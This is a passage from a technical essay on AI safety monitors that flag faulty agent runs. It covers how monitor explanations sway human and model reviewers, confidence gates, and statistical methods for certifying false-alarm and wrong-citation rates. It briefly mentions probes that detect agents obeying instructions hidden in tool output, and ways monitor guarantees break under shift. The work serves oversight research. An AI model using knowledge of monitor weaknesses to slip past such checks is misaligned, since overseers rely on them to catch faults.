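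Explanations also overturned firm rejections. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added. Some of those changes would have happened anyway, since generic filler text produced the same reversal in 10% of cases. But the judges did respond to what the text said, since all 14 became more likely to reject an answer when its explanation came from a different question.

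Signal detection theory separates two possible causes. A judge might have become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, or it might have become readier to accept any answer. If W is the share of wrong answers rejected, C is the share of correct answers rejected and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

$$d' = z(W) - z(C), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(W) + z(C)\,].$$

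d′ measures discrimination, and a lower c means more willingness to accept. By the averages in the table, a plain justification raises d′ only from 0.54 to 0.61 but lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues got much the same result judge by judge, with a clear shift towards acceptance and no clear change in discrimination.

Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judges also accepted more of the correct answers. That near-balance depends on having similar numbers of correct and wrong answers. Let p be the share of a monitor's flags that are right. If a second model reviewed them with the average rates above, a plain justification would change its share of correct decisions by

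$$0.107\,p - 0.127\,(1-p),$$

which is positive only when p is above 0.54. The table gives the number of correct decisions per 1,000 flags.

| Share of flags that are right | No explanation | Plain justification | Confirm every flag unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 750 | 845 | 950 |
| 60% | 630 | 643 | 600 |
| 9% | 455 | 349 | 90 |

The bottom row uses the share estimated earlier for the monitor that was given only requests and replies, if 5% of runs were faulty. In that row, explanations would lead to about 100 fewer correct decisions. This pattern gives some support to a confidence gate even if explanations are no more accurate at high confidence, because they push the second model towards "yes", which is usually right when the monitor's confidence is high. But at 95%, confirming every flag without reading it would work even better, so the explanation adds nothing there beyond the confidence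 score.

Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, although Luna was misled on a separate set of images. Cai and colleagues told ten of the other judges to judge conservatively, which raised their rejection of wrong answers by an average of 25% in relative terms. Telling the judge to answer the question itself before judging raised it by 13%. The conservative instruction raised the rejection rate by 22.7 points for one Gemma model but lowered it by 1.0 point for an InternVL model, so an operator would have to test it on the model in use.

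### Long explanations and faulty ones

People are also easily reassured. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed about 300 people answers and explanations from three older LLMs and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models' own confidence, which the participants couldn't see, separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the participants' estimates.

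In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, made people more confident than short ones of 24 to 34 words, which in turn made them more confident than a bare sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." The extra text didn't help people spot errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the same pattern in a small user study. When explanations followed the AI's prediction, the average confidence rating rose from 3.61 to 3.81, but accuracy didn't improve.

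A visibly bad explanation could in principle serve as a warning. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) tested this in a randomised trial in which 1,058 people guessed the ages of faces in photographs. Many saw a model's guess and a heat map of the parts of the image that supposedly mattered. Some maps were genuine, some came from a model trained to rely on the background, and some were random blobs around the edge of the picture.

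Neither kind of faulty map significantly reduced how closely people followed the model. People rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being clear and reasonable, not far below the 5.37 for genuine ones. One participant noticed that the AI had picked out the face badly but accepted its guesses because the ages sounded about right. The trial can't rule out a modest loss of trust, and a false sentence about a log may be easier to recognise than a misplaced heat map. Even so, an operator shouldn't count on reviewers to treat a poor rationale as evidence of a false alarm.

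### Explanations that change with confidence

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested something close to a gate in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. People decided whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Under the *adaptive* rule, the AI explained only its top answer when its confidence was high, and its top two answers when its confidence was low. On the review tasks, it explained a label by highlighting the words that supported it.

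As intended, the rule made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low. But they didn't make significantly better decisions than people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. On beer reviews, people who saw that simpler display were 89% accurate, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. Explanations written by a person instead of a program made no significant difference either.

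The makeup of the review tasks helps explain this. Each task had 50 reviews, and the threshold was the AI's median confidence, about 89%. The AI was wrong on seven of the 25 reviews below the threshold and one of the 25 above it. Most of the errors were therefore among the uncertain answers, but 18 of those 25 answers were still correct. A person who merely became more suspicious of them would often overrule the AI when it was right. To benefit, people also had to work out which of the uncertain answers were wrong, and the second explanation apparently didn't help them do that.

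Explaining only the AI's preferred answer made people less accurate on beer reviews and law school questions when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, it made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, probably because most people could see the AI's mistakes there themselves.

Steyvers and colleagues examined a gentler rule that changes an explanation's wording but not its content. They simulated it by keeping only the judgements where the wording already matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" at low confidence. In those judgements, people were better at estimating when the model was right. Their own answers didn't improve, because they rarely knew enough to correct the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

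Hedging also did little to help the language models that read justifications in a study by Zhu and colleagues. The researchers rewrote the least confident responses to sound unsure and varied how many they rewrote. If confidence had identified the right responses to hedge, rewriting only some of them should have worked best. In most settings, rewriting all or none worked best, and the gain in verifiability was usually below 0.02.

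### The case for explaining uncertain flags

The main objection to a confidence gate is that it withholds explanations when the reviewer needs them most. A reviewer will probably confirm a flag at 0.95 confidence with or without reasons, but at 0.55 the reviewer has a real decision to make and gets only a long log, with no indication of where to start. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) supports part of this objection. Participants relied less on an AI when it displayed low confidence, and they reported more mental effort.

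In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse gate, which explains only the uncertain cases. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, on 191 questions where its confidence was unusually low. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on the questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller rise wasn't statistically significant.

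Explanations of uncertain answers did no visible harm here, even though the AI was wrong on most of these questions. But about two-thirds of the gain came from questions the AI got right, where people took up its suggestions. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the answers they came with. A shortlist of two is a big help when a question has ten possible answers. A monitor has only two verdicts, so a shortlist of both wouldn't help the reviewer, although a shortlist of two suspicious steps might.

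Xu and colleagues also tried breaking each question into parts and giving people the parts the AI was unsure about. This raised accuracy on tasks such as reading long stories and searching for facts. It made no difference on three sets of questions about detecting deception, which are the closest to monitoring. Xu and colleagues suggest this was because the parts dealt with the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

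### Evidence to check and arguments to accept

A defender of the gate can reply that it could hide the rationale for an uncertain flag and still show a quotation. The reviewer would then have something to check without being given a conclusion to accept.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this distinction at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their AI searched the web to check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, and they measured its confidence as the share of up to 50 samples that gave the same rating. Over the whole set, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Leaving just those sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

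The team then tried ten forms of help for the raters, with different combinations of search results, selected quotations, reasoning, ratings and confidence. When raters saw the AI's explanation, rating and confidence, they followed it too often. When they saw only the search results and quotations, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies raters were right on about 85% of the 280 uncertain sentences. Some of that gain may come from practice, since the unassisted ratings came from an earlier round.

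This result supports both the objection and the reply. People benefited from help with uncertain cases, and a gate that hid everything would have removed that benefit. But only the evidence helped, and the AI's opinion of it made things worse. As the raters gained experience, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that gave them a conclusion became harmful. An operator with experienced reviewers may therefore benefit less from quotations than these figures suggest.

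Showing the evidence and the rationale together may work less well than showing the evidence alone. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Sun and colleagues gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with the source documents one click away. People named the documents as the most useful information whether or not the AI was right, was confident or gave reasons. But they used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, and went back to them when the explanation seemed weak. A reviewer with a fluent rationale may likewise never open the log.

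An explanation can also include the evidence itself. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. Zhu and colleagues likewise improved verifiability only by adding information. For maths, they compared each solution with alternatives and marked the steps that looked wrong. For factual questions, they had a stronger model check each claim and inserted its objections into the text. Rewriting justifications to be simpler, more structured or more professional had no consistent effect.

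Pointing to evidence may also mislead reviewers, which would be a harder problem for the reply. In a further experiment by Cai and colleagues, judges decided whether an answer named the right object in a picture. They rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when given no explanation, 57.5% when given a plain justification, and 50.3% when the picture also had a red box around the object named in the answer. The box marked a real object, but the wrong one, and it seems to have made the answer look better supported.

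The box always came with a justification, and the readers were models, so the experiment doesn't show how a pointer without a justification affects people. It does suggest that the reply works only for some quotations. In the refund case, the monitor can quote the refund call, but every correct refund includes a similar call. A list of every tool call before the payment would be better evidence, because if the flag were a false alarm, a reviewer could see the eligibility check in the list.

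## Setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee

Some of what reviewers see will be wrong, whether the operator shows them a rationale, a quotation or only a verdict. The operator can set a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted cases below a target with a stated probability. This requires a *calibration set* of labelled cases that resemble those the monitor will be used on. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who described the trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970.

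Two simpler ways of choosing a threshold often miss their target. Jung and colleagues tried both with GPT-4 as the judge, splitting the labelled data at random into a calibration set and a test set 1,000 times. They wanted 90% agreement with people on comparisons of summaries and 85% on comparisons of chatbot answers. The first method treats GPT-4's confidence as its probability of agreeing with people, so they set the thresholds at 0.90 and 0.85. This met the target in 42% of splits for summaries and 0.1% for chatbot answers. The second method chooses the loosest threshold whose observed error rate on the calibration set meets the target. It succeeded in 48% of splits for summaries and 54% for chatbot answers. We should expect it to succeed about half the time, because the true error rate is roughly as likely to be above the observed rate as below it.

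### Testing from the strictest threshold down

Jung and colleagues' own method replaces the observed error rate with an upper bound. Suppose a threshold λ accepts n labelled cases, of which k are wrong. The bound is the highest true error rate R at which k or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least δ:

$$\hat{R}^{+}(\lambda) = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\}.$$

Here Bin(n, R) is the number of errors in n independent cases that each go wrong with probability R. With δ = 0.05, the bound is at least as high as the true error rate in 95% of calibration sets. This holds even if the confidence score isn't calibrated.

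The operator then tests thresholds from strictest to loosest, stops at the first one whose bound exceeds the target α, and uses the last one that passed. The table gives an invented example with 250 labelled verdicts and a target of 10%.

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error | Bound, δ = 0.05 | Bound, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 0 | 0.0% | 7.2% | 10.9% |
| 0.90 | 69 | 2 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
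| 0.85 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| 0.80 | 130 | 9 | 6.9% | 11.8% | 13.9% |
| 0.75 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 9.5% | 11.1% |

With δ = 0.05, the first three thresholds pass and 0.80 fails, so the operator uses 0.85 and the monitor answers on 40% of cases. The operator can't use 0.75, even though its bound is below 10%, because the procedure stopped at 0.80.

Stopping at the first failure lets the operator test five thresholds without lowering δ. To certify any threshold whose true error rate is above 10%, the procedure must first pass the strictest such threshold by luck, which happens with a probability of at most 5%. But one unlucky failure ends the search. If the first threshold accepts fewer than 29 cases, it fails even when every verdict is right, and the operator can certify nothing.

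### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

The bound holds even with a poor confidence score, but the judge abstains more often. Jung and colleagues therefore built a better score, *Simulated Annotators*. They prompt the judge five times, each time with example choices from a different human annotator, and average the resulting probabilities. On one set of chatbot comparisons, this lowered GPT-4's expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72.

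They also use a cascade of judges, starting with a cheap one, Mistral 7B. If its confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to GPT-3.5, and if GPT-3.5 is also unsure, to GPT-4. The system abstains if GPT-4 is unsure too. Each judge has its own threshold, calibrated with a third of δ on only the cases that the earlier judges were too unsure to decide. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it stays below the target if all three do.

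| Result with δ = 0.10 | Summaries, 90% target | Chatbot answers, 85% target |
|---|---|---|
| Splits that met the target | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| Cases with a verdict | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4's share of the verdicts | 43.5% | 17.5% |

With five simulated annotators, using the cascade to judge the chatbot answers cost almost three times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one annotator, it cost about a third less than GPT-4, and coverage fell only to 60.9%. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge searches the web instead of escalating to a larger model, and abstains only if it is still uncertain afterwards.

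### The confidence-interval rule

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies similar bounds to models that answer questions. Its rule checks every threshold on a list fixed in advance and takes the loosest one that passes. Since any of the K thresholds could pass by luck, the theorem uses δ/K instead of δ for each test. In the example above, δ/K is 0.01, and none of the five thresholds passes.

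Their published algorithm is less strict than the theorem. It uses the full δ at every threshold and keeps searching after a failure, so it would choose 0.75 in the example. They justify this by citing the strictest-first method, but that method has to stop at the first failure. The average error rate in their experiments still usually stayed below the target, but an operator who wants the guarantee should follow the theorem or stop at the first failure.

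A third option is to choose the threshold on one set of labelled cases and test only that threshold on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) compares this with testing all the candidates, using 125 candidate rules. Testing them all splits δ = 0.05 into 0.0004 for each rule, while testing only one keeps the full 0.05. If no errors occur, certifying an error rate of at most 10% takes 75 accepted cases when all the rules are tested and 29 when only one is.

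The choice of bound also affects whether a threshold can be certified. Dong and Shinnou compare the exact binomial bound with a simpler one based on Hoeffding's inequality. To certify an error rate of at most 10%, the simpler bound requires 150 error-free cases, while the exact bound requires 29. On a set of trivia questions with a 5% target, the simpler bound yielded no threshold in any of 100 random splits for six of the seven models. The exact bound yielded one in every split for four of them.

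In their test on common-sense questions with a 5% target, the exact bound certified a threshold for the Vicuna 13B model in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average error rate in those 14 was 5.5%. This need not violate the guarantee, which counts a split as a success if the system certifies nothing. But a certificate is easy to misread when certification is rare, because the splits that pass are often those whose calibration data happened to contain unusually few errors. An operator who keeps drawing new calibration sets until one passes is likely to end up with such a split.

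### A shortlist before a single choice

A step citation is a choice among many candidates, and confidence behaves differently there than in a choice between two. A judge has to spread its probability over all the candidates, so a top score of 0.3 could be strong evidence among 20 options and meaningless among three. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, split the choice into two stages for this reason:

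1. For each calibration case, they record how highly the judge ranked the response that people preferred. They then find a number k such that the judge's top k candidates contain the preferred response in a new case with a probability of at least 1 − α.
2. Within this shortlist, they measure the gap between the judge's choice and the runner-up, and test thresholds on the gap from the strictest down. If the gap is large enough, the system gives a single answer, and otherwise it abstains.

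If the second stage keeps errors within the shortlist below ε, the accepted answers agree with people at a rate of at least (1 − ε)(1 − α). With both set at 10%, the guaranteed rate is 81%. Unlike the first stage's guarantee, this one assumes that the shortlist is no more likely to have missed the right answer when the gap is larger. Li and colleagues support this assumption with experiments but do not prove it.

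With ten candidates, an open 120-billion-parameter GPT model agreed with people on 54% to 60% of cases when it answered them all. With its best score, the two-stage method answered 64% to 72% of cases and met the 81% target in at least 95% of splits. A single-stage method with the same score answered 50% to 58% of cases and reportedly met the target in 72% to 79% of splits.

The coverage gain is plausible, but the success rates are hard to accept. For one single-stage rule with an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge, agreement averaged 77% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, yet Li and colleagues report that it reached 81% in 53.8% of splits. With that mean and standard deviation, agreement could reach 81% in at most a third of splits. They attribute the single-stage failures to confidence that no longer ranks cases properly. But the argument for strictest-first testing implies that poor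 ranking should make the procedure stop early rather than certify bad thresholds.

For step citations, a guaranteed shortlist can be very long. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* built sets of consecutive steps with an 80% chance of containing the decisive error. On the human-labelled Who&When runs, the best method removed only 31% of each run on average, leaving a reviewer more than two-thirds to read. The guarantee holds however bad the scores are, because the method compensates for poor scores with longer sets. On artificial errors in grade-school maths, where there was enough data to fine-tune the scoring model, the best sets of consecutive steps removed up to 80% of a run.

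### Guarantees for alarms

A monitor that watches an agent at work must instead decide when to raise an alarm. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) give each new step a safety score and raise an alarm at the first step whose score falls below a threshold. They control either the share of safe outputs that trigger an alarm or the share of unsafe outputs that don't.

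Their less demanding method is *conformal risk control*. With n labelled outputs of the relevant kind and an observed error rate R̂(λ), it requires

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon,$$

which amounts to adding one imaginary case that went wrong. If there are no errors, nine outputs are enough for a 10% target and 19 for 5%. However, the guarantee covers only the average over many possible calibration sets, so the operator's own threshold may well exceed the target. *LEC* (2025), which also controls the average, kept more answers than methods based on upper bounds. Its mean error rate was 4.97% for a 5% target, which suggests that many of the 500 splits went over. Schirmer and colleagues also test an upper-bound version, which they recommend when a single failure is costly and labelled data is plentiful.

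In tests on maths solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B, both versions kept false alarms at the guaranteed level. They flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. A more complex method caught more wrong solutions but flagged them later. The choice of safety score mattered more than the choice of version. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, using a process reward model's scores caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions, while using Mistral's own token probabilities caught about half.

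### A second loss for explanations

All these guarantees cover only the kind of error that the labels record. If the labels record whether each verdict was right, the guarantee doesn't cover the monitor's reasons for its verdicts. The monitor described earlier that flagged every large refund was right on about 95% of its flags but gave the right reason for only 47.5%. With enough labelled verdicts, an operator could certify that its error rate is under 10% and then show reviewers explanations, most of which are wrong.

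The operator therefore needs a second loss. Consider only "faulty" verdicts, since these carry the explanations. Let c be the confidence in the verdict, and let s be the score that decides whether to show the explanation, which may be c itself or a learned score for explanation quality. The two error rates are

$$R_V(\lambda) = P(\text{verdict wrong} \mid c \ge \lambda), \qquad R_E(\lambda,\tau) = P(\text{explanation wrong} \mid c \ge \lambda,\; s \ge \tau),$$

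and the joint requirement is

$$P\bigl(R_V \le \alpha_V \;\text{ and }\; R_E \le \alpha_E\bigr) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Testing each loss at level δ/2 is the simplest way to keep the chance that at least one certificate is wrong to at most δ. This bound holds even if the two kinds of error tend to occur together.

The two rates can be far apart. All 257 flags from Mohammadi's 14-billion-parameter judge were correct, but 40 of them cited the wrong step. If we treat the flags as independent, we can be 95% confident that both of these bounds hold on runs like those in the test set: at most 1.4% of the judge's flags are false alarms, and at most 21% of its citations are wrong.

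One test can certify both the explanation error rate and the verdict error rate if the operator shows an explanation with every accepted flag. Every false alarm then comes with a wrong explanation, so the explanation error rate is at least as high as the verdict error rate. Certifying that the explanation error rate is at most 10% therefore certifies the same limit for verdicts. The operator needs two tests if the gate hides some explanations or the verdicts have a stricter target.

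A gate that hides every explanation never shows a wrong one, so the requirement should also set a minimum coverage. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* includes such a minimum alongside its limit on errors, and *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) certifies the error rate, the acceptance rate and the usefulness of the system together. Each added requirement uses part of δ. Neither work treats a verdict and its explanation as separate outputs. Dong and Shinnou leave guarantees for several risks to future work.

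### How many labelled cases

If the true error rate were α, the chance of seeing no errors in n accepted cases would be (1 − α)ⁿ. To certify α, this chance must be no larger than δ, so

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

For a 10% error rate and δ = 0.05, this gives 28.4, so the operator needs 29 cases. For a 5% error rate, it gives 58.4, so the operator needs 59. If two losses split δ equally, each gets 0.025, and certifying a 10% error rate takes 36 cases for each loss. The table also gives the numbers needed when some cases are wrong.

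| Wrong cases | One loss, 10% | One loss, 5% | Each of two losses, 10% | Each of two losses, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 36 | 72 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 54 | 110 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 70 | 142 |

A flag can count towards both losses if someone has labelled both its verdict and its explanation, but only shown explanations count towards the second loss. If the gate shows explanations for half of the accepted flags, the operator needs about 72 accepted flags to get 36 labelled explanations. The two losses can also have different limits. With no errors, a 5% limit on wrong verdicts requires 72 cases, and a 20% limit on wrong explanations requires 17.

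These are minimums, and a good monitor will often fail the test with so few labelled explanations. A monitor whose explanations are wrong 5% of the time has only a 16% chance of getting 36 in a row right. With 200 labelled explanations, the test for a 10% limit allows up to 11 wrong ones, and the same monitor would pass about 70% of the time. An operator should therefore plan to label hundreds of explanations.

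All these numbers apply to a single threshold chosen without looking at the test cases. An operator can choose λ and τ on half of the labelled flags and test each loss once on the other half. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) split their calibration data similarly in *SHIFT-JEV*, proposing thresholds on one half and certifying them on the other.

### What breaks the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested classifiers that read an agent's activations to predict whether it would obey instructions hidden in a tool's output. One threshold was certified to keep false alarms below 10%, but it produced false alarms in 18.7% of the test cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a rate that high would have had a probability of about 0.2%.

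A change in the mix of faults can raise the share of wrong citations even if the judge itself does not change. All of the wrong citations by Mohammadi's judge were on premature stops, which made up 19% of its flags. If premature stops rose to 40% of flags, the share of wrong citations would rise from 16% to 33%.

Replacing the monitored agent with a new model could have the same effect, though the evidence is mixed. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from another, they still met the target in more than 90% of splits. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that reusing one calibration across models can materially distort estimates of the models' accuracy, especially when the models are being compared.

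Saeed and colleagues tested models that choose among fixed options on several kinds of shifted data. With a learned risk score, the error rate exceeded a 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, compared with 5 to 15 when they used the model's highest probability. A certificate at their 90% confidence level would allow about three failures even without a shift. No method can guarantee an error rate under an unseen shift, but an operator can watch for shifts. A simple test on how often the model chose each option detected 95% to 99% of changes in how often each option was correct. Detectors based on confidence missed these changes. The operator of a monitor can similarly track the share of runs it flags and the fault types it reports.

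**Repeated cases.** The formulas require independent cases, so ten explanations of the same run don't count as ten cases. Gao also points out that false alarms burden operators per task, not per attempt. If a monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of attempts and an agent makes ten independent attempts at each task, about 40% of tasks will have at least one false alarm. In another of Gao's tests, the calibration set had only 23 independent clean cases, too few to certify even a 10% false-alarm rate. The monitor therefore abstained throughout, and Gao did not count the absence of false alarms as a success.

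A guarantee computed on a test set with many faults doesn't hold for live runs where faults are rare, because false alarms make up a larger share of the flags there. Labelling flags from live runs avoids this problem, and nobody has to read the runs that the monitor passed.

Certifying the rate of missed faults requires reading many more runs, because only faulty runs count. If 1% of live runs are faulty, finding 29 faulty ones means reading about 2,900 random runs. Injecting faults into correct runs takes less work, but the certificate then covers injected faults and not necessarily the ones agents commit.

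To label an explanation, a person has to find the real fault, which takes longer than confirming that a run failed. An operator may therefore have thousands of labelled verdicts but only a few dozen labelled explanations. The extra verdicts don't tighten the bound on the second loss. They could help train a better score for choosing explanations, but the operator would still have to test that score on labelled explanations.

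If an operator has an LLM label the rest, the certificate limits how often the monitor's explanations disagree with that LLM, which may share the monitor's mistakes.

**Disputed labels.** Even with human labels, the certified error measures disagreement with the people who labelled the cases. Jung and colleagues found that, on average, 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on cases their system judged, and 82% on cases where it abstained. Abstaining therefore removed some disputed cases, but not all.

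Step labels are disputed too. The people who relabelled runs in *AgentProcessBench* disagreed with about 16% of the original labels. If people disagreed as often about which step to cite, even a perfect monitor would appear wrong in about 16% of cases, and no threshold could reliably certify a 10% limit.

A labelling convention can shift the result even further, as it did when Naagarajan and Streif told a judge to cite the step where the agent gave up. The operator has to choose the convention before calibrating and tell reviewers what it is, because a reviewer who expects the root cause will think many of the certified citations point to the wrong step.

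## Rules for deciding which explanation to show

An operator who knows roughly how often explanations are right at each confidence can choose among five rules, listed below from simplest to most complex. Each rule uses the run, the verdict, its confidence c and the explanation. To compare the rules, we apply each to the same queue of 200 flags, using the step accuracies from the know-or-guess model. We calculate totals from unrounded figures.

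| Confidence | Flags | Real faults | Right step cited | Wrong step cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 95 | 86 | 14 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 48 | 35 | 25 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 24 | 9 | 31 |
| All | 200 | 167 | 131 | 69 |

The reviewer must see every flag, whichever rule the operator picks for explanations. If the operator withheld flags with confidence below 0.90 along with their explanations, nobody would review 72 of the 167 real faults. Low confidence is a reason to check more carefully. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which estimates how likely AI agents are to have completed their tasks, the fifth of runs with the lowest confidence contained half of all the errors.

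The display should indicate when the software has hidden an explanation, since a reviewer who sees a blank may assume that the monitor had no reasons. The operator should also store the hidden explanations and label a sample of them. Otherwise, the operator can't find out whether the rule hides good ones.

### Rule 1: show everything with the confidence attached

1. Send the reviewer the verdict, c and the whole explanation.
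2. Label c as confidence in the verdict.

This rule requires nothing extra. On the example queue, reviewers see all 131 right citations and all 69 wrong ones. The rule fails when a reviewer confirms a false alarm because the explanation is fluent, or mistakes the verdict's confidence of 0.80 for a rating of the explanation. An operator with labelled explanations can reduce the second problem by adding a line such as "At this confidence, the cited step is right in about 59% of flags."

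People respond to a confidence figure. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, every participant saw the AI's certainty and chose whether to use its verdict or do more research. They used the verdict 63% of the time when certainty was high and 47% of the time when it was low. The claims differed between the two conditions, so the difference may not be due entirely to the certainty figure.

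### Rule 2: hide the explanation below one threshold

1. If c ≥ t, show the verdict, c and the explanation.
2. Otherwise, show the verdict, c and a note that the software has hidden the explanation.

The rule adds no computation, but the operator needs labelled explanations to choose t. Reviewers also have to search the log themselves when a flag has no explanation. With t = 0.90, the gate shows 100 explanations, of which 86 are right. It hides the other 100, of which about 45 are right and 55 wrong. Of those 55, 28 accompany false alarms and 27 cite the wrong step for a real fault.

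Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong explanation does. Let B be the benefit of showing a right explanation, H the harm of showing a wrong one, and a the share of explanations that are right at a given confidence. Showing them pays if

$$a\,B > (1-a)\,H, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \frac{H}{B} < \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

For the three groups in the queue, the ratio of right to wrong explanations, a/(1 − a), is 6.1, 1.4 and 0.3. A threshold of 0.90 is therefore best only if a wrong explanation does between 1.4 and 6.1 times as much harm as a right one does good. If harm and benefit are equal, the operator should also show the explanations at 0.80.

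The rule fails when confidence doesn't predict which explanations are right. For the monitor described earlier that cites the right step on 70% of real faults at every confidence level, the gate would hide 50 of the 117 correct citations in this queue.

Hiding explanations may have the side benefit of getting reviewers to look at more of the evidence. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, 83% of the people who got no written explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who got one. But they were no better at deciding when to use the AI's verdict. Each claim also had only two documents of evidence, and a reviewer facing a long log might not open all of it.

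### Rule 3: change the kind of explanation with confidence

1. If c ≥ 0.90, show the step citation and the rationale.
2. If c is between 0.70 and 0.90, show only quotations from the log.
3. If c < 0.70, describe both readings of the run, or state what the monitor could not determine.

The operator must now set two thresholds, and the monitor needs an extra call to write the text for the lowest tier, which adds 40 calls on the example queue.

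The top tier shows the same 100 explanations as the single threshold. In the middle tier, if the monitor only quotes the step it would have cited, about 35 of the 60 quotations point to the real fault. Reviewers then see 121 correct citations instead of 86, and the number of correct citations hidden from them falls from 45 to nine. Wrong citations rise from 14 to 39, but the 25 added are quotations with no supporting argument.

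The middle tier has some experimental support. When Jain and colleagues gave human raters search results and quotations on uncertain cases, the raters' accuracy improved, but adding the AI's opinion made it worse. The quotations must give the reviewer enough evidence to reject the flag if it is wrong. For a flag about a missing eligibility check, they should therefore cover every tool call before the refund.

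For the lowest tier, an operator might prefer a shortlist of the two most suspicious steps. In the know-or-guess model this barely helps. At a confidence of 0.60, a second step raises the chance of including the real fault only from 23% to 27% or 28%, because the monitor is mostly guessing. A statement of what is unclear could be more useful. For the refund run, it might read:

> The log shows no eligibility check before the refund. This run is faulty if every refund requires one, but clean if reading the policy at step 3 counts as confirming eligibility.

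A reviewer who knows the shop's procedure could settle that in seconds.

The tiers' weakness is that a monitor can be confident even when the evidence is mixed. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, had three LLMs vote on whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

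The panel took a side on 28 of the 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting. Its confidence in those 28 verdicts averaged 0.90, compared with 0.93 for correct verdicts on one-sided evidence. Sixteen of the 28 would pass a threshold of 0.90. These cases need both readings, but the tiers would give most of them a one-sided rationale.

Asking a judge separately whether the evidence supports both sides might catch some of the conflicting cases where it takes a side. Xu put this question to four newer judges in a fresh prompt, asking whether there was material support for each side. The two judges that passed Xu's checks on the method, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, reported a conflict in 66% and 62% of the conflicting cases where they had taken a side. They also reported one in 8% and 12% of the one-sided cases they had judged correctly. An operator could therefore use the two-reading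 format when the judge reports a conflict, as well as when its confidence is low. The dataset's labels are open to dispute, however, because when two people reviewed 20 of the claims, there was none that both considered conflicting.

### Why an uncertain verdict needs its uncertainty explained

A normal rationale gives the reasons for a verdict and omits whatever lowered the confidence, so the same rationale can accompany a confident verdict and a doubtful one. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) formalizes this for classifiers built from decision trees. It starts from *abductive explanations*, which are minimal sets of facts about a case that guarantee the classifier's verdict, whatever the other facts are.

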